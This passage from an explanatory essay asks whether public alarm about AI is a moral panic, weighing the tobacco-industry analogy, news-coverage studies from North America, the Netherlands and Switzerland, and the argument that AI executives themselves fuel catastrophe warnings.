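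Many critics reply that industries use the word "panic" to protect themselves. Third Bit's *Regulation Works* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compares technology companies with American cigarette makers, who set up a research committee in the 1950s and told the public that the evidence was inconclusive. Internal documents later showed that tobacco executives had understood the risks long before the public. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents and other sources to argue that some industry groups complain of over-regulation as a deliberate strategy, which may be one reason so few of their 88 cases held up.

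The tobacco trade still uses the term "moral panic". Tobacco Reporter's *Taming the Moral Panic* applies it to worries about teenage vaping and gives video games as a precedent. The trade magazine had some scientific support, citing an article by 15 former presidents of the leading scientific society for the study of smoking, who thought the concerns were overblown. The magazine has an interest in vaping, but readers should still judge the article on its evidence.

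An interested party's opinion is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Meta's chief lobbyist would probably have called the fears a panic whether or not they were justified. The same goes for a campaign group that raises money by warning about AI, as Grady and Castro point out. Companies' private documents are much better evidence, because executives who believed cigarettes were safe would not have written privately about the risks.

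People who warn about AI face the same suspicion. Hogg reports that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team, suggested that large companies found fear of AI convenient because it might spare them competition from freely available models. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had warned that the technology might cause human extinction, replied that he had left Google to speak freely.

### Is the news coverage a panic?

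Researchers have begun to measure whether journalists treat AI as a menace. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12,924 English-language news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Roughly 9,000 were mainly about AI, and the rest came up in the same searches but were about something else. Piper and Pearman used two AI models to identify the moral of each story and assess its tone.

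North American stories about AI more often carried a lesson of caution, with words such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation". They were negative 33.1% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative 40.8% of the time, so the AI coverage doesn't look like a panic about AI in particular.

When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since a story's tone can be negative because it warns about AI. The two models also agreed only moderately on the words summing up each lesson. The articles end the month before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so they miss the coverage of most chatbot deaths.

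Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested the theory more directly in the Netherlands. They combined 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 with repeated surveys of the same adults, 750 of whom remained in the analysis at the end. If a panic had been starting, coverage should have grown and become more negative, and readers should have become more worried.

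Dubèl and colleagues found that coverage of ChatGPT declined slightly and that the share of negative sentences about it fell. The people surveyed came to expect a slightly smaller and slightly better effect on society. Those who saw more news about ChatGPT heard of it sooner, but the tone of that news had no measurable influence on their opinions. The study was preregistered, which makes its undramatic results more convincing. But it covers only one country and one product, and its articles start more than a month after ChatGPT came out, so it would have missed a brief early burst of alarm.

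*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), by contrast, reports that between 2022 and 2023 people surveyed in Switzerland became less willing to accept decisions made by AI and wanted more human control, especially in medicine. The researchers suspect that news stories about AI's failures contributed to the change, but they did not test this. The two findings are compatible, because someone can think that ChatGPT will be good for society and still not want a machine to decide whether to stop a patient's treatment.

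The tone and volume of media coverage don't show whether a warning is true. An accurate report about faked nudes of schoolgirls would also be negative, and Mazur found that hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as others.

### An alarm from inside the industry

Leaders of AI companies have warned that AI might destroy civilisation, which comic publishers never said of comics. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that this reverses the usual pattern of a panic. In Cohen's account, the alarm comes from outsiders such as editors, bishops and politicians, but much of the alarm about AI, they say, comes from the chief executives and investors who sell it. Saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful, which attracts money and draws attention away from problems such as energy use and surveillance. The education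 consultant José Picardo also observes in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (2026) that the people building AI are, unusually, among those raising the loudest alarm.

Luccioni and LaCroix show that the warnings could serve the companies' interests, but not that the people giving the warnings are insincere. Hinton's departure from Google is one piece of evidence against a purely commercial motive. There is also some precedent for an industry supporting action against its own products, as parts of the British video trade wanted a law on horror videos.

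Their argument also applies mainly to warnings of catastrophe. Complaints about AI-generated content have largely followed the old pattern, with parents, campaigners and journalists raising the alarm and companies such as OpenAI and xAI defending themselves.
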